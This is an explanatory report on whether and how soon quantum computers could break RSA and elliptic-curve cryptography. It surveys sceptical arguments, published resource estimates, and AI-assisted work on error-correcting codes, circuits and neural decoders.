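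The Helios data already provide some evidence against Kalai's conjecture. If his model held for every pair at the 0.1% error rate of the machine's bare two-qubit gates, at least ten of the 37 data qubits in the distance-7 code should have failed together more than 100 times in the experiment's 580,000 cycles. The code can reliably correct only three errors, so many of those events should have caused logical failures, but the team saw only three logical failures. The comparison is rough because the model is only illustrative and Kalai leaves the exact rate open. A much lower rate would fit the data, but it would also make the conjecture much weaker.

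A direct test needs only three qubits. An experimenter would treat the chain above as a single gate between qubits 1 and 3, run it on 16 combinations of input states, and use the outputs to estimate how often both qubits get scrambled together. A rate close to a single gate's would support Kalai, and a rate close to the square of that would count against him. The main difficulty is separating this signal from errors in preparing and reading the qubits. One critic told Kalai that experimenters would think the test too unlikely to succeed to be worth their time, and Kalai called that a fair assessment.

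Ordinary progress may settle the matter anyway. Kalai doubts that anyone can create a distance-15 surface code with the noise properties that fault tolerance requires. Such a code needs 449 physical qubits, about four times as many as Willow has. If its error rate followed the scaling law, with no excess of large error bursts, little of his objection would remain.

### Dyakonov and Levin on precision

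The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov has objected that a 1,000-qubit machine has about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes, each of which can vary continuously, and that nobody could ever control so many.

The objection misdescribes what engineers control, which is pulses that act on one or two qubits at a time. The number of pulses grows with the length of the computation, not with the number of amplitudes. The pulses don't have to be perfect, because error correction also handles small deviations. If the required precision rose steeply with size, larger codes would stop outperforming smaller ones. So far, larger codes have kept doing better up to distance 7, and the distance-15 experiment would test this objection too.

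Leonid Levin, one of the founders of computational complexity theory, makes a deeper version of this objection in *Polynomial Time and Extravagant Models* (2003). He points out that the amplitudes in Shor's algorithm are so small that their first significant digits lie hundreds of decimal places out. He writes, "We have never seen a physical law valid to over a dozen decimals," and sees no reason to trust quantum mechanics so far beyond the precision of any test.

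Levin also argues that a test may be impossible. To confirm that a large quantum computer is in a typical state of the predicted kind, a measuring device would have to distinguish that state from every state that differs too much from it. He calculates that the device would have to be larger than the universe. He worries that progress will stop at computers of some modest size and nobody will be able to find out why.

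In *Multilinear Formulas and Skepticism of Quantum Computing*, Aaronson answers that ordinary probabilities get just as small. Any particular sequence of a thousand coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and nobody concludes that probability theory fails for coins. Amplitudes and probabilities both evolve linearly, so a small error in either doesn't grow during the computation. Levin responds that probabilities are never negative, so an unlikely outcome can count as evidence against a theory, whereas amplitudes can cancel and have no such meaning.

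That difference is real, but the theory is still testable. Aaronson points out that a machine that ended up far from the predicted state would be enough to refute quantum mechanics, even if nobody could measure that state exactly. For factoring, anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors.

Experiments have also moved into the range beyond a dozen decimals, which Levin called untested. A random state of 100 qubits has about 10³⁰ amplitudes, with a typical size of 10⁻¹⁵. Google and Quantinuum have run random circuits of about that size, and Aaronson says the samples still show a clear statistical signal of the predicted distribution. Hagar objects that nobody can check that signal directly at this size, so the claim depends on extrapolation from smaller circuits and on assumed error models.

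Experiments with about 100 logical qubits could close this gap. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) proposes first running random circuits with error correction, so that the output is nearly perfect, and then running circuits whose results an outsider can verify. Success would greatly weaken Levin's argument at that scale, although a code-breaking machine would need more than ten times as many logical qubits.

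### Palmer on a limit set by gravity

In his paper, Aaronson also challenged sceptics to say exactly what separates the quantum states that laboratories have already made from the states needed to factor large numbers. Tim Palmer, a physicist at Oxford, has given an unusually specific answer. In *Rational Quantum Mechanics* (2025), he predicts that the advantage of algorithms such as Shor's will stop growing at a few hundred perfect qubits, or 1,000 at most.

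In Palmer's theory, amplitudes can take only discrete values. The squared size of an amplitude must be a fraction with a fixed, enormous whole number L as its denominator, and a similar rule applies to its phase. A qubit then holds L bits of information, and N qubits hold N × L bits. But quantum mechanics describes N qubits with 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 separate quantities, which grows much faster. If L were only 16, five qubits would hold 80 bits, enough for their 62 quantities, but six would hold 96 bits, too few for their 126. Beyond this point, he argues, an algorithm that uses all of these quantities loses its advantage over ordinary computers.

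He estimates L by assuming that gravity sets the size of the steps, and takes his numbers from an existing theory of how gravity might collapse a superposition. This gives a limit of about 200 qubits for quantum dots, 300 for photons and 400 for trapped ions. The version of Shor's algorithm he considers needs 2,049 perfect qubits to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number, so he predicts that no quantum computer will ever factor one.

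Each step adds an assumption. Nobody has seen gravity collapse a superposition, and Palmer has to extend the formula to cover photons, which have no mass. The theory also gives less assurance that elliptic curves are safe, a case he doesn't discuss. His limit falls between 200 and 400 qubits, and P-256 has 256 bits, so whether the limit would protect that curve may depend on the type of qubit and on how widely the computation spreads over the possible states.

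Aaronson replied to Palmer that he was glad the theory makes such a clear prediction, and that he hoped its supporters wouldn't change the prediction if it failed. The planned experiments with 100 logical qubits are too small to test the theory. The test is to run Shor's algorithm, or another algorithm that spreads across all the available states, on more than 400 good logical qubits and eventually on more than 1,000. Palmer expects the output to get noisier as the machine approaches the limit, however well it is shielded. He thinks a test could be possible within five years.

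Levin's and Palmer's objections hold only if quantum mechanics itself fails, and it has passed every test so far. Kalai's objection requires only that the noise be worse than the theorem allows. It seems more serious because it departs less from known physics and because Google's unexplained bursts show that noise can still surprise people. However, those bursts came about once an hour, and Kalai's model would have produced them many times a second.

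### What this means for a superintelligent system

If the laws of physics rule out an error-corrected quantum computer, an AI could not build one either. It could at most discover the obstacle sooner than people would. It might start with existing data. Error-correction experiments record every parity check, and Kalai suggests searching those records for unusually large groups of simultaneous errors. He also proposes using proof-checking software to verify the fault-tolerance theorems, with particular attention to their exact assumptions about noise.

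If the known design works as described, an AI can use it as a specification, and the remaining problem is to manufacture and operate the machine.

In a wide range of intermediate cases, the machine is possible but needs a material or a type of qubit that nobody has yet found. Preskill notes that researchers first ran programmable circuits on neutral atoms in optical tweezers only a few years ago, and that this now looks like one of the most promising approaches. Another new approach could similarly overtake the current leaders. A superintelligent system might propose good candidates much faster than people do and rule out many bad ones by calculation.

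But some properties of a new device only show up when someone runs it. If bursts come once an hour, collecting 100 of them to study takes about four days on one chip. If a new design cut the rate to one a month, confirming the improvement would take many months on a single chip, or several days on a hundred chips, which someone would first have to make.

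## How large a code-breaking machine must be

In 2019 the leading estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key was 20 million physical qubits. By October 2026 there were estimates of about 900,000, 100,000 and 23,000 for the same key, and one of about 10,000 for a 256-bit elliptic curve. Some of the reductions came from better mathematics, and others came from assuming better hardware than anyone has, so the falling estimates don't show how soon a code-breaking machine could be built.

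### How an estimate is built

An estimate starts with a circuit designed for perfect qubits, which sets the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates. The physical error rate and the length of the computation then determine the code distance, and therefore how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs. Connectivity, meaning which qubits can interact directly, limits the choice of error-correcting code. The gate count and the time per error-correction cycle determine how many hours or years the computation takes.

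Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, works through all of this for RSA-2048. He assumes a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbours, an error rate of 0.1% per operation, a cycle of 1 microsecond and a control system that reacts within 10 microseconds. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The circuit needs about 1,400 logical qubits. Factoring one key takes about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over nine or so separate runs.
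2. A run lasts 12 hours. With up to 1,600 logical qubits and a million cycles a second, that gives about 70 trillion opportunities for a logical error. Gidney therefore aims for one error in 10¹⁵ per logical qubit per cycle, which lets 93% of runs finish cleanly.
3. At the assumed error rate, the surface code reaches that target at distance 25, with 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit, including some space between patches.
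4. Most logical qubits sit idle at any moment, and a denser code can store them. The 1,280 idle ones take 430 physical qubits each, or 550,400. The 131 active ones take 177,112, and the area that prepares magic states and performs gates takes another 170,352. The total is 897,864.
5. The magic-state area can supply one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds. Adding up the operations in the circuit gives 12 hours per run, and 4.96 days for all the runs, including replacements for those that fail.

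The total depends heavily on the error rate. Gidney's figures correspond to a Lambda of about 12. Helios has reached that, but its cycles are thousands of times slower than he assumes. Willow is fast enough, but its Lambda was only 2.14 in 2024. Reaching the target of one error in 10¹⁵ with qubits as good as Willow's were then would require distance 81 and about 13,400 physical qubits per active logical qubit, ten times Gidney's figure.

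*Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) estimates the requirement for RSA-2048 at the error rates that laboratories have measured on superconducting chips. The median is 4.6 times the usual figure, and the 90% interval spans a factor of about forty. The estimate of "under a million" therefore assumes chips that are somewhat better than today's, as well as far larger.

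### Cheaper RSA on the same hardware

Gidney makes the same hardware assumptions that he and Martin Ekerå made for their 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits and eight hours, so the difference between the two estimates comes entirely from mathematics and design.

The biggest change was in the arithmetic. Shor's algorithm multiplies together many 2,048-bit numbers, and the obvious place to keep the running product is a register of 2,048 qubits. The early circuit in Beauregard's *Circuit for Shor's algorithm using 2n+3 qubits* needs 4,099 logical qubits for a key of this size. To save gates, the 2019 design used more qubits, about 6,190 according to *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026). Gidney recalls that people widely assumed no design could use fewer logical qubits than the key has bits.

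In 2024 the cryptographers Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher got below it by working with remainders. To multiply 7 by 11 this way, a computer first takes the remainders of both numbers after division by 3, 5 and 7. It then multiplies the remainders separately for each divisor, using only single-digit numbers, and gets 2, 2 and 0. The answer is 77, the only whole number below 105 (3 × 5 × 7) that leaves those three remainders.

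The factoring circuit does the same with roughly 20,000 primes of 21 bits each. It handles them one at a time and adds each one's contribution to a running total, keeping only the leading 33 bits. The result is approximate but accurate enough to find the period. The circuit no longer needs a large register for the product, so the main register left is the one that holds the exponent. Gidney shortens that too, to 1,280 qubits, which requires the extra runs.

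The original version of this method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which would have made it too slow to be useful. Gidney cut that number more than a hundredfold. He also made the machine smaller by using the denser storage for idle qubits and cultivation, which shrinks each magic-state factory from 120 surface-code patches to 12.

Most of the twentyfold drop in qubits came from accepting an attack that takes about 15 times as long. Multiplying qubits by days of running time gives 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a reduction of only a third. This is still a very good trade for an attacker who can wait five days, because the size of the machine is the main obstacle.

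### Denser codes and quieter qubits

Later estimates for RSA-2048 cut the number of qubits further by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits could factor the key in about a month. It assumes the same error rate and cycle time as Gidney, but does not restrict qubits to interacting with their nearest neighbours.

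This lets them use quantum low-density parity-check codes, or qLDPC codes. The surface code is the simplest member of this family. In the others, a parity check can involve qubits that are far apart, which lets a block of qubits hold many logical qubits. One block that Webster and colleagues use stores 16 logical qubits at distance 24 in 1,620 physical qubits, including those used to perform gates. Sixteen surface-code patches of the same distance would need 18,416.

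Babbush and colleagues object not only to the undemonstrated links but also to the codes, which they say lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders. Webster and colleagues did simulate logical error rates, so the first complaint is about how thoroughly anyone has tested the codes. The lack of an efficient decoder seems more serious, because a decoder that falls behind can stall the whole computation. Webster and colleagues defend the links by replying that none has to reach beyond one block, however large the machine gets. But a block of 1,620 qubits laid out flat is about 40 qubits across, so a link within it could still reach far beyond nearest neighbours.

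The lowest estimate for breaking RSA-2048 on superconducting hardware is 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days, from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the French company Alice & Bob. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that stores its state in two opposite oscillations of an electromagnetic field. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer and phase flips only linearly more common. With enough photons, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips, so it needs far fewer qubits.

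The estimate assumes that bit flips almost never happen. In one run, 22,593 qubits operate for 7.84 hours each, or about 20 years in total, so if each qubit flipped once a year, nearly every run would fail. Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that each qubit must go about 100 years between flips. Two months would be enough for a much smaller test problem that ordinary computers can already solve, but they acknowledge that even this is far longer than anything measured so far.

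The team also estimates that if cat qubits flipped about once an hour, an extra layer of error correction would bring the total to about 45,000 qubits. That would still be a twentieth of Gidney's figure, and it assumes a much more believable qubit. Doubling the phase-flip rate, from 0.05% to 0.1%, matters less and raises the count to 25,673. The 100-year assumption makes 22,593 the least useful of the team's figures for judging how close an attack is.

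### Elliptic curves need a smaller machine

Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so the quantum computer does arithmetic on smaller numbers. *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020) noted that this makes elliptic curves more vulnerable than RSA to quantum attack. A 3,072-bit RSA key and a 256-bit curve give roughly the same protection against ordinary computers, but Gidney's method needs about 19 billion Toffoli gates to break the RSA key, while Google's circuit needs at most 90 million to break the curve.

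The resources needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography have also fallen quickly. The 2020 circuits used 2,124 logical qubits, down from 2,338, and 119 times fewer T gates. *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023) estimated that the attack would need 126,133 cat qubits and nine hours. Pappalardo and colleagues now give a rough upper limit of about 30,000 cat qubits and one hour, with the same unrealistic assumption about bit flips as before.

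Babbush and colleagues at Google have designed two circuits for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. One uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The lowest gate count published before that was about 200 million, in a design that needed about 9 million physical qubits on photonic hardware. Google estimates that its circuits would need under half a million physical qubits on a superconducting machine with an ordinary flat grid.

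Because Google withheld the circuits, outsiders had to rely on its cryptographic proof, and Babbush and colleagues had to revise the first version to fix a software bug that undermined it. An openly published design now provides better evidence because anyone can inspect it. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) reports that an independent group published the design in June 2026 and that it needs similar resources for the main arithmetic step.

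### Fast and slow clocks

The control system's reaction time limits how fast a superconducting machine can run. Babbush and colleagues assume 10 microseconds, so 90 million Toffoli gates take 900 seconds, or 15 minutes. They add 50% for overheads, which gives about 23 minutes.

Neutral atoms and trapped ions are 100 to 1,000 times slower per operation. An atom-based machine moves its atoms between steps and then reads them out with light, and the move and the readout can each take from 100 microseconds to several milliseconds.

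Machines that move their atoms have slow clocks, but they can bring any two atoms together, which suits qLDPC codes with very long links. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a code that packs 1,224 logical qubits into 4,350 atoms, plus more atoms for the parity checks. This is just enough logical qubits for Google's 1,200-qubit circuit. The paper's smallest complete design uses 9,739 atoms, and a faster one uses 11,961. The team works at the company Oratomic and includes John Preskill, so his support for this estimate is not independent.

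Packing logical qubits so tightly makes it hard to operate on just one of them. The machine has to move a group of them into a separate processing block, perform gates there and move them back. On the 11,961-atom machine, each Toffoli gate takes about 19 joint measurements of logical qubits on average, and each measurement takes about 13 cycles, for a total of roughly 253 cycles per gate. Cain and colleagues assume cycles of 1 millisecond, so one gate takes about a quarter of a second and 90 million gates take 264 days.

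Google's design takes 15 microseconds per gate, about 17,000 times less than the atomic machine. The atomic machine's slower clock accounts for a factor of 1,000, and its design accounts for the remaining factor of 17. Better design could remove much of the factor of 17, but the clock speed depends mainly on lasers, cameras and how fast atoms can move.

Cain and colleagues' 26,000-atom version takes 10 days because it runs many gates at once. Ordinary quantum circuits add two 256-bit numbers by carrying from one digit to the next, which takes at least 256 steps in a row. Another type of adder works out the carries in groups, which takes only about 32 steps but uses extra logical qubits and up to 130 magic states at a time.

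In Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, Maria Violaris, a physicist at the rival company Oxford Quantum Circuits, says the small, slow machine mostly combines things that laboratories have already shown to work separately. She says the fast one relies on more speculative assumptions, and the details support her. The fast machine needs up to 130 gates in parallel, while simulations of the underlying technique, on related codes, have tested about ten parallel measurements. Cain and colleagues call their qubit counts for that design preliminary.

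The small machine, with 9,739 atoms, isn't close to being built either. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but that array did no computing, and the largest fault-tolerant experiments used about 500. Those experiments took several milliseconds per cycle, while the design assumes one. Even if built, the machine would take about three years to break a single elliptic-curve key. Factoring RSA-2048 would require a larger version with 11,033 atoms and take about 120 years.

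More atoms could shorten an attack, but a machine with a slower clock needs more of them to reach the same speed. Babbush and colleagues calculate that an attack that has to finish in nine minutes would consume half a million T states, a type of magic state, per second. With cycles of 1 microsecond, about 25,000 physical qubits could produce them, a small addition to a machine of half a million qubits. With cycles of 100 microseconds, the same output would take 2.5 million physical qubits.

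### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Error rate and cycle | Main hardware requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1%, 1 µs | Flat grid, nearest neighbours |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | 897,864 | 5 days | 0.1%, 1 µs | Flat grid, nearest neighbours |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | 0.1%, 1 µs | Longer links between superconducting qubits |
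| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, 1 µs | About 100 years between bit flips |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Just under 0.1%, 1 ms | Movable atoms, over 1,000 gates in parallel |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 0.1%, 1 µs | Flat grid, nearest neighbours |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | 0.07%, 1 ms | Movable atoms |
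| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | Just under 0.1%, 1 ms | Movable atoms, 130 gates in parallel |

Only the two estimates with Gidney's name on them and Google's estimate for elliptic curves assume comparable hardware. Żarski and colleagues warn against comparing the rows of such tables directly, because they estimate resources with different models. For example, Webster and colleagues calculate that their design could factor RSA-2048 in a month with under 100,000 qubits, but would need 9.5 million on neutral atoms with a 1-millisecond cycle, about a hundred times as many, solely because the clock is slower.

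The counts also cover different things. Cain and colleagues use the same atoms to measure the two types of parity check one after the other, so they count only half as many check qubits as a machine that measures both at once would need. Pappalardo and colleagues worked out the full layout only for RSA-2048 and reused parts of it for elliptic curves, so their curve estimate is larger than their RSA estimate. Cain and colleagues also extrapolate their error rates, because the failures they need to rule out are too rare to simulate directly.

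Apart from its size, Google's half-million-qubit grid relies less on unproven technology than any of the other machines. Among the small machines, the 11,961-atom one relies on it least. Most of its parts exist, but they would have to work together for nearly nine months, with a lower error rate and at a higher speed than they do today.

### How much further the numbers could fall

Gidney's improvements since 2019, and most of Google's for elliptic curves, required only mathematics and computer time. A superintelligent system would face the fewest delays in this part of the project, because it wouldn't need a laboratory to invent a better adder or a denser code, and it could test many candidates by simulation.

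The public contest ECDSA.fail already invites anyone to submit a circuit for adding two points on an elliptic curve, which accounts for most of the attack's computation. Each entry's score is its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. By late July 2026 the best entry scored less than half as much as the reference circuit. Żarski and colleagues describe the recent progress as partly AI-assisted, but note that the two circuits' scores follow different counting rules.

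No known theorem rules out much larger reductions. *Quantum Complexity for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems* (2023) comes closest for elliptic curves. It proves that the number of successive group operations (point additions, for a curve) must grow at least in proportion to key length. Shor's algorithm is already optimal by this measure, up to a constant factor. *A New Approach to Generic Lower Bounds* (2024) extends this type of analysis to factoring.

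The proof for discrete logarithms covers only generic algorithms, which ignore how the points are written down, so a method that exploited a special feature of the curve could do better. The proof also counts point additions without setting a minimum for the qubits or gates each one needs, and much of the recent progress came from doing each addition with fewer of them.

A better factoring algorithm is also possible. In 2023, 29 years after Shor's paper, the computer scientist Oded Regev found a variant that needs far fewer gates per run. For a key of *n* bits, the gate count grows roughly as *n*^1.5 instead of *n*², according to *Unconditional correctness of recent quantum algorithms for factoring and computing discrete logarithms* (2024). But Regev's algorithm must be run about √*n* times, and its original version needs many more qubits than Shor's. Pappalardo and colleagues judge that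 even the improved versions are less practical than the best forms of Shor's algorithm. More work could change that, as few people have had long to improve them.

The researchers who produce the estimates expect smaller gains. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut his qubit count by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. The count fell to 100,000 less than a year later, under different assumptions. Cain and colleagues think denser codes might halve their smallest machine, to about 5,000 atoms, and that better circuits and error correction could cut the running time of their fastest one by more than a factor of ten. They expect further large cuts in the number of atoms to require either more accurate physical qubits or circuits that use fewer logical qubits.

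The 11,961-atom machine uses about ten atoms for each of its 1,200 logical qubits, and no code can use fewer than one. So better codes could cut the number of atoms by at most another factor of ten, and in practice by much less, because a code with no spare qubits can't correct errors. The number of logical qubits is harder to bound. For RSA, the number needed stayed above the number of bits in the key for 30 years, then fell to about two-thirds of that within a year of the remainder method appearing. A superintelligent system might well find another reduction like that.

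If it did, and also achieved the twofold reduction from denser codes, breaking a 256-bit curve might take only 2,000 or 3,000 atoms, fewer than laboratories have already trapped. The machine would still have to keep those atoms computing for days or months, with errors below one in a thousand operations.

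## What AI has already contributed to quantum computing

The error-correcting codes that keep Oratomic's atom counts small came from a search that used AI, and one team member thinks the team would probably have given up on the design without it. Researchers have also used AI to decode errors, tune quantum processors and write proofs. The apparent size of the gains often depends on which older method they are compared with.

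### Designing codes and circuits

The Oratomic team used OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that applies a kind of natural selection to computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and a way to score it. A language model such as Gemini or Claude proposes changes, the tool scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.

Error-correcting codes suit this kind of search. A small table of numbers defines each code that Cain and colleagues developed, and in one case only eight entries remain to be chosen, each between 0 and 32. That allows about 1.4 trillion tables. Testing them all is impractical, because estimating one code's distance took the team at least 25,000 decoder runs for each of the two types of error. These estimates are only upper limits, so the true distances could be lower than the 20 or 24 the team quotes.

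Robert Huang, a co-author of the paper, told Ostrovsky that the key algorithms at first performed "about 1,000 times worse" and that the design wouldn't have worked. He tried OpenEvolve without expecting anything useful. It went through thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in a way he considered new. Without it, he says, the team would probably have tried a few ideas and concluded the whole thing was impossible.

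Huang doesn't say what the factor of 1,000 measures. If he meant the logical error rate, the gap was smaller than it sounds. With a Lambda of 10, increasing a surface code's distance from 19 to 25 lowers that rate by a factor of 1,000 and takes about 70% more physical qubits.

Ostrovsky reported that the draft paper didn't mention AI, but an appendix to the published version credits "an LLM-assisted heuristic computer search" with four of the new codes. This confirms that AI contributed to the work, but not that its contribution was decisive. The evidence that it was decisive comes from statements by people who founded a company based on the result. They plan to publish a separate paper on how they used AI.

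People still did much of the work. Preskill said the researchers were the primary drivers because they asked the right questions and guided the AI toward useful answers. The team also spent months verifying what the AI found. A better search for error-correcting codes doesn't validate the paper's other assumptions. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton researcher who runs a competing company, told Ostrovsky that many of the paper's assumptions are untested and that it's "very easy" to reduce the machine's estimated size by assuming better qubits.

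It's also unclear from Huang's account how much the language model added, since a simpler search might have found good codes too. Liu and Marquardt (2026) compared language models with simpler searches in *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*. They had language models evolve programs that build codes with fewer than 600 data qubits. They then ran random mutation and hill climbing, which keeps any small change that helps, in the same framework for the same number of steps. The best language model beat every run of both methods. Some of its codes improved on published ones, and the leading results have exact, certified distances. This is better evidence than Oratomic's that language models help with code design, although the codes are much smaller.

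Other searches have had more modest results. The usual benchmark is IBM's gross code, which stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits at distance 12. Quantum Computing Report (2026) describes AI-generated candidates from IBM with comparable predicted performance. One stores 16 logical qubits in 288 data qubits at the same distance, so it needs more data qubits per logical qubit, 18 instead of 12. *OmniQEC* (2026) presents a system that screens candidates using little computation, then simulates the promising ones under realistic noise. With 240 physical qubits in total, its codes outperformed the gross code.

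AI agents have also reduced the resources that code-breaking circuits need, including in the ECDSA.fail contest. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) describes the method, in which agents write programs that construct circuits, and a fixed checking program scores every entry and rejects invalid ones. The check can be exact because an ordinary computer can often confirm that a circuit is valid without simulating quantum states. The results are only as trustworthy as the checking program, so much of the human work goes into choosing the goal and getting that program right.

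Established researchers are adopting the method too. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Gidney, Babbush and others on using agents to find more efficient circuits. Gidney and Babbush led the estimates for machines with an ordinary flat grid.

### How a neural network learns to decode

Matching, the standard decoding method for surface codes, pairs up the parity checks that changed and looks for the most likely set of errors that would connect them. Its basic form treats bit flips and phase flips separately, even though one fault can cause both.

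A neural network learns its own rules from simulated examples:

1. A simulator adds random errors to a code and calculates the resulting parity checks over several cycles.
2. Since the simulator chose the errors, it can also calculate whether they flipped the logical qubit.
3. The network receives only the parity checks and outputs a probability that the logical qubit flipped.
4. The training program compares that output with the right answer, adjusts the network slightly and moves on to a new example.

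Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a neural decoder published in 2024, was an early success. Li and colleagues note that it had a lower logical error rate than matching on surface-code data from Sycamore, an older Google chip, so the gain extended to noise from real hardware. But decoders must also be fast. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Jin, Yelin and Gu, 2026) reports that the real-time version of AlphaQubit's successor, AlphaQubit 2, can take up to a millisecond to return a decision, and that no neural decoder had kept up with 1-microsecond cycles beyond distance 11.

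### Cascade and the waterfall

*Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues, 2026) introduced Cascade, a neural-network decoder from a Harvard group. It takes advantage of the error-correcting codes having much the same structure throughout. Each layer of the network applies one set of learned rules at every parity check, combining information from that check's neighbours in space and time. The early layers resolve small, isolated groups of errors, and later layers deal with larger patterns until information has crossed the whole code.

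Training took up to 300 million simulated examples. The network made little progress when it started on very noisy examples, so the team began with low noise and then increased it. The largest version needed about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, a small amount of computing by the standards of AI research.

Cascade's logical error rate on the gross code was about one in 10 billion per cycle at a physical error rate of 0.1%. This is about 4,000 times lower than with BP+OSD, a common older decoder, and 17 times lower than with Relay, a newer one. Tesseract, a search program that can take up to a second per run, is about as accurate as Cascade, so Cascade's main achievement is making nearly optimal decoding fast.

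The group also found that the logical error rate fell faster than expected from the code distance. Six errors in the wrong places can make the gross code fail, so under the usual formula, halving the physical error rate should divide the logical error rate by 2⁶, or 64. In simulations at moderate noise, halving the physical error rate divided the logical error rate by about 2¹¹, or 2,000. Gu and colleagues call this steep drop a waterfall.

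This happens because very few sets of six errors are fatal, while fatal sets of about eleven are much more common. At moderate noise, the larger sets cause most of the failures. The smaller sets dominate only when errors become very rare, and the slope then returns to roughly the usual one. Older decoders hide the effect because they also fail on many small sets that a better decoder could correct.

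If the waterfall also appears on real hardware, estimates based on distance alone overstate the number of qubits needed. At a physical error rate of 0.2%, a surface code decoded with Cascade reached about one error in a billion cycles at distance 15, while basic matching needed distance 19. This reduces the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 721 to 449. A version of matching that accounts for links between bit flips and phase flips achieves most of this gain, with a Lambda of 7.8, compared with 8.4 for Cascade and 5.0 for basic matching.

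Cascade, unlike matching, has no proof that it corrects every set of errors smaller than half the code distance. The network might consistently decode some small pattern of errors wrongly, and the logical error rate would then stop falling however good the qubits became. Gu and colleagues saw no sign of this down to about two errors in 100 billion cycles. Gidney's factoring design needs a rate 20,000 times lower, and simulating enough cycles to test that directly would take an enormous amount of computing.

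Cascade also outputs a confidence level with each answer. In a test on a smaller code with high noise, discarding the least confident 5% of runs lowered the error rate to a level that an earlier method reached only by discarding 95%. Preparing magic states also relies on discarding doubtful attempts, so this could save a lot of time there.

*CoDecoder* (2026) describes a copy of Cascade that other researchers built for a smaller code. A chain of decoders that passed only 2% to 5% of cases to this copy made 7% to 11% fewer mistakes than the copy did alone. This suggests that accuracy can still improve somewhat, at least on that code. All of Cascade's own results come from simulated noise, and several of its authors have ties to the neutral-atom company QuEra.

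### Making decoders fast enough

Cascade takes about 40 microseconds per cycle on a single graphics processor, which is fast enough for trapped ions and neutral atoms but far too slow for superconducting chips.

Jin and colleagues therefore redesigned it as Rapids, which runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. They made the network much sparser and limited many of its weights to small whole numbers, so that multiplying by 5, for example, becomes a shift and an addition. Each layer has its own circuit, which starts on the next cycle's checks as soon as it has passed on its results from the last cycle. Adding layers therefore uses more of the chip but doesn't reduce the number of cycles it can process per second.

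Rapids processes each cycle of a distance-19 surface code in under a microsecond on one FPGA. In simulations with a physical error rate of 0.15%, it made 240 times fewer logical errors than union-find, the only decoder previously shown to keep up at that distance, and nearly 10 times fewer than matching. Union-find would need a distance of about 31 to do as well as Rapids, which would raise the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 721 to 1,921.

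Rapids takes 20 microseconds to return a decision, twice the reaction time that Babbush and colleagues assume. At that speed, their 18-minute attack on an elliptic curve would take about 36 minutes, or longer if it needed larger codes. A version running on two FPGAs takes 13 microseconds, and Jin and colleagues estimate 6.5 microseconds for a custom chip, which they have not built. The risk that slow decoding would stall a superconducting machine therefore looks much less serious, although Rapids still has to work with a live processor and a complete computation.

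Speed claims need particular care because the decoders being compared often run on different hardware. Gu and colleagues report throughput 3,000 to 100,000 times that of existing decoders, but they compare a graphics processor handling large batches with decoders running on a single processor thread. The Quantum Insider's *NVIDIA Says AI Decoder Achieved up to 347 X Cut* (2026) reports a 347-fold reduction in errors and a sevenfold increase in speed for an AI-assisted colour-code decoder. These are NVIDIA's own best figures, for a distance-31 code, and they compare a large graphics system with an ordinary processor.

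In all these cases people designed the decoder, and training only set its weights. IBM has gone further and had AI agents design decoder hardware. Ivezic (2026), in *AI Chip Design*, reports that the agents cut a decoder's estimated latency 52-fold at a cost of $26. The delay in a working system also depends on the finished circuit and its links to the quantum processor. Even a 52-fold cut may not be enough if the original decoder is slow, since it would only bring a latency of 5,200 microseconds down to 100.

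### Tuning and running quantum processors

Google and DeepMind tested a reinforcement learning program to keep Willow's controls in tune. It tries small changes and favours those that improve a score. The score comes from parity checks that the machine already has to run, since better-tuned controls trigger fewer of them. The same project produced Willow's best memory result, but the chip and the decoder also contributed, so the result doesn't show how much the learning program helped.

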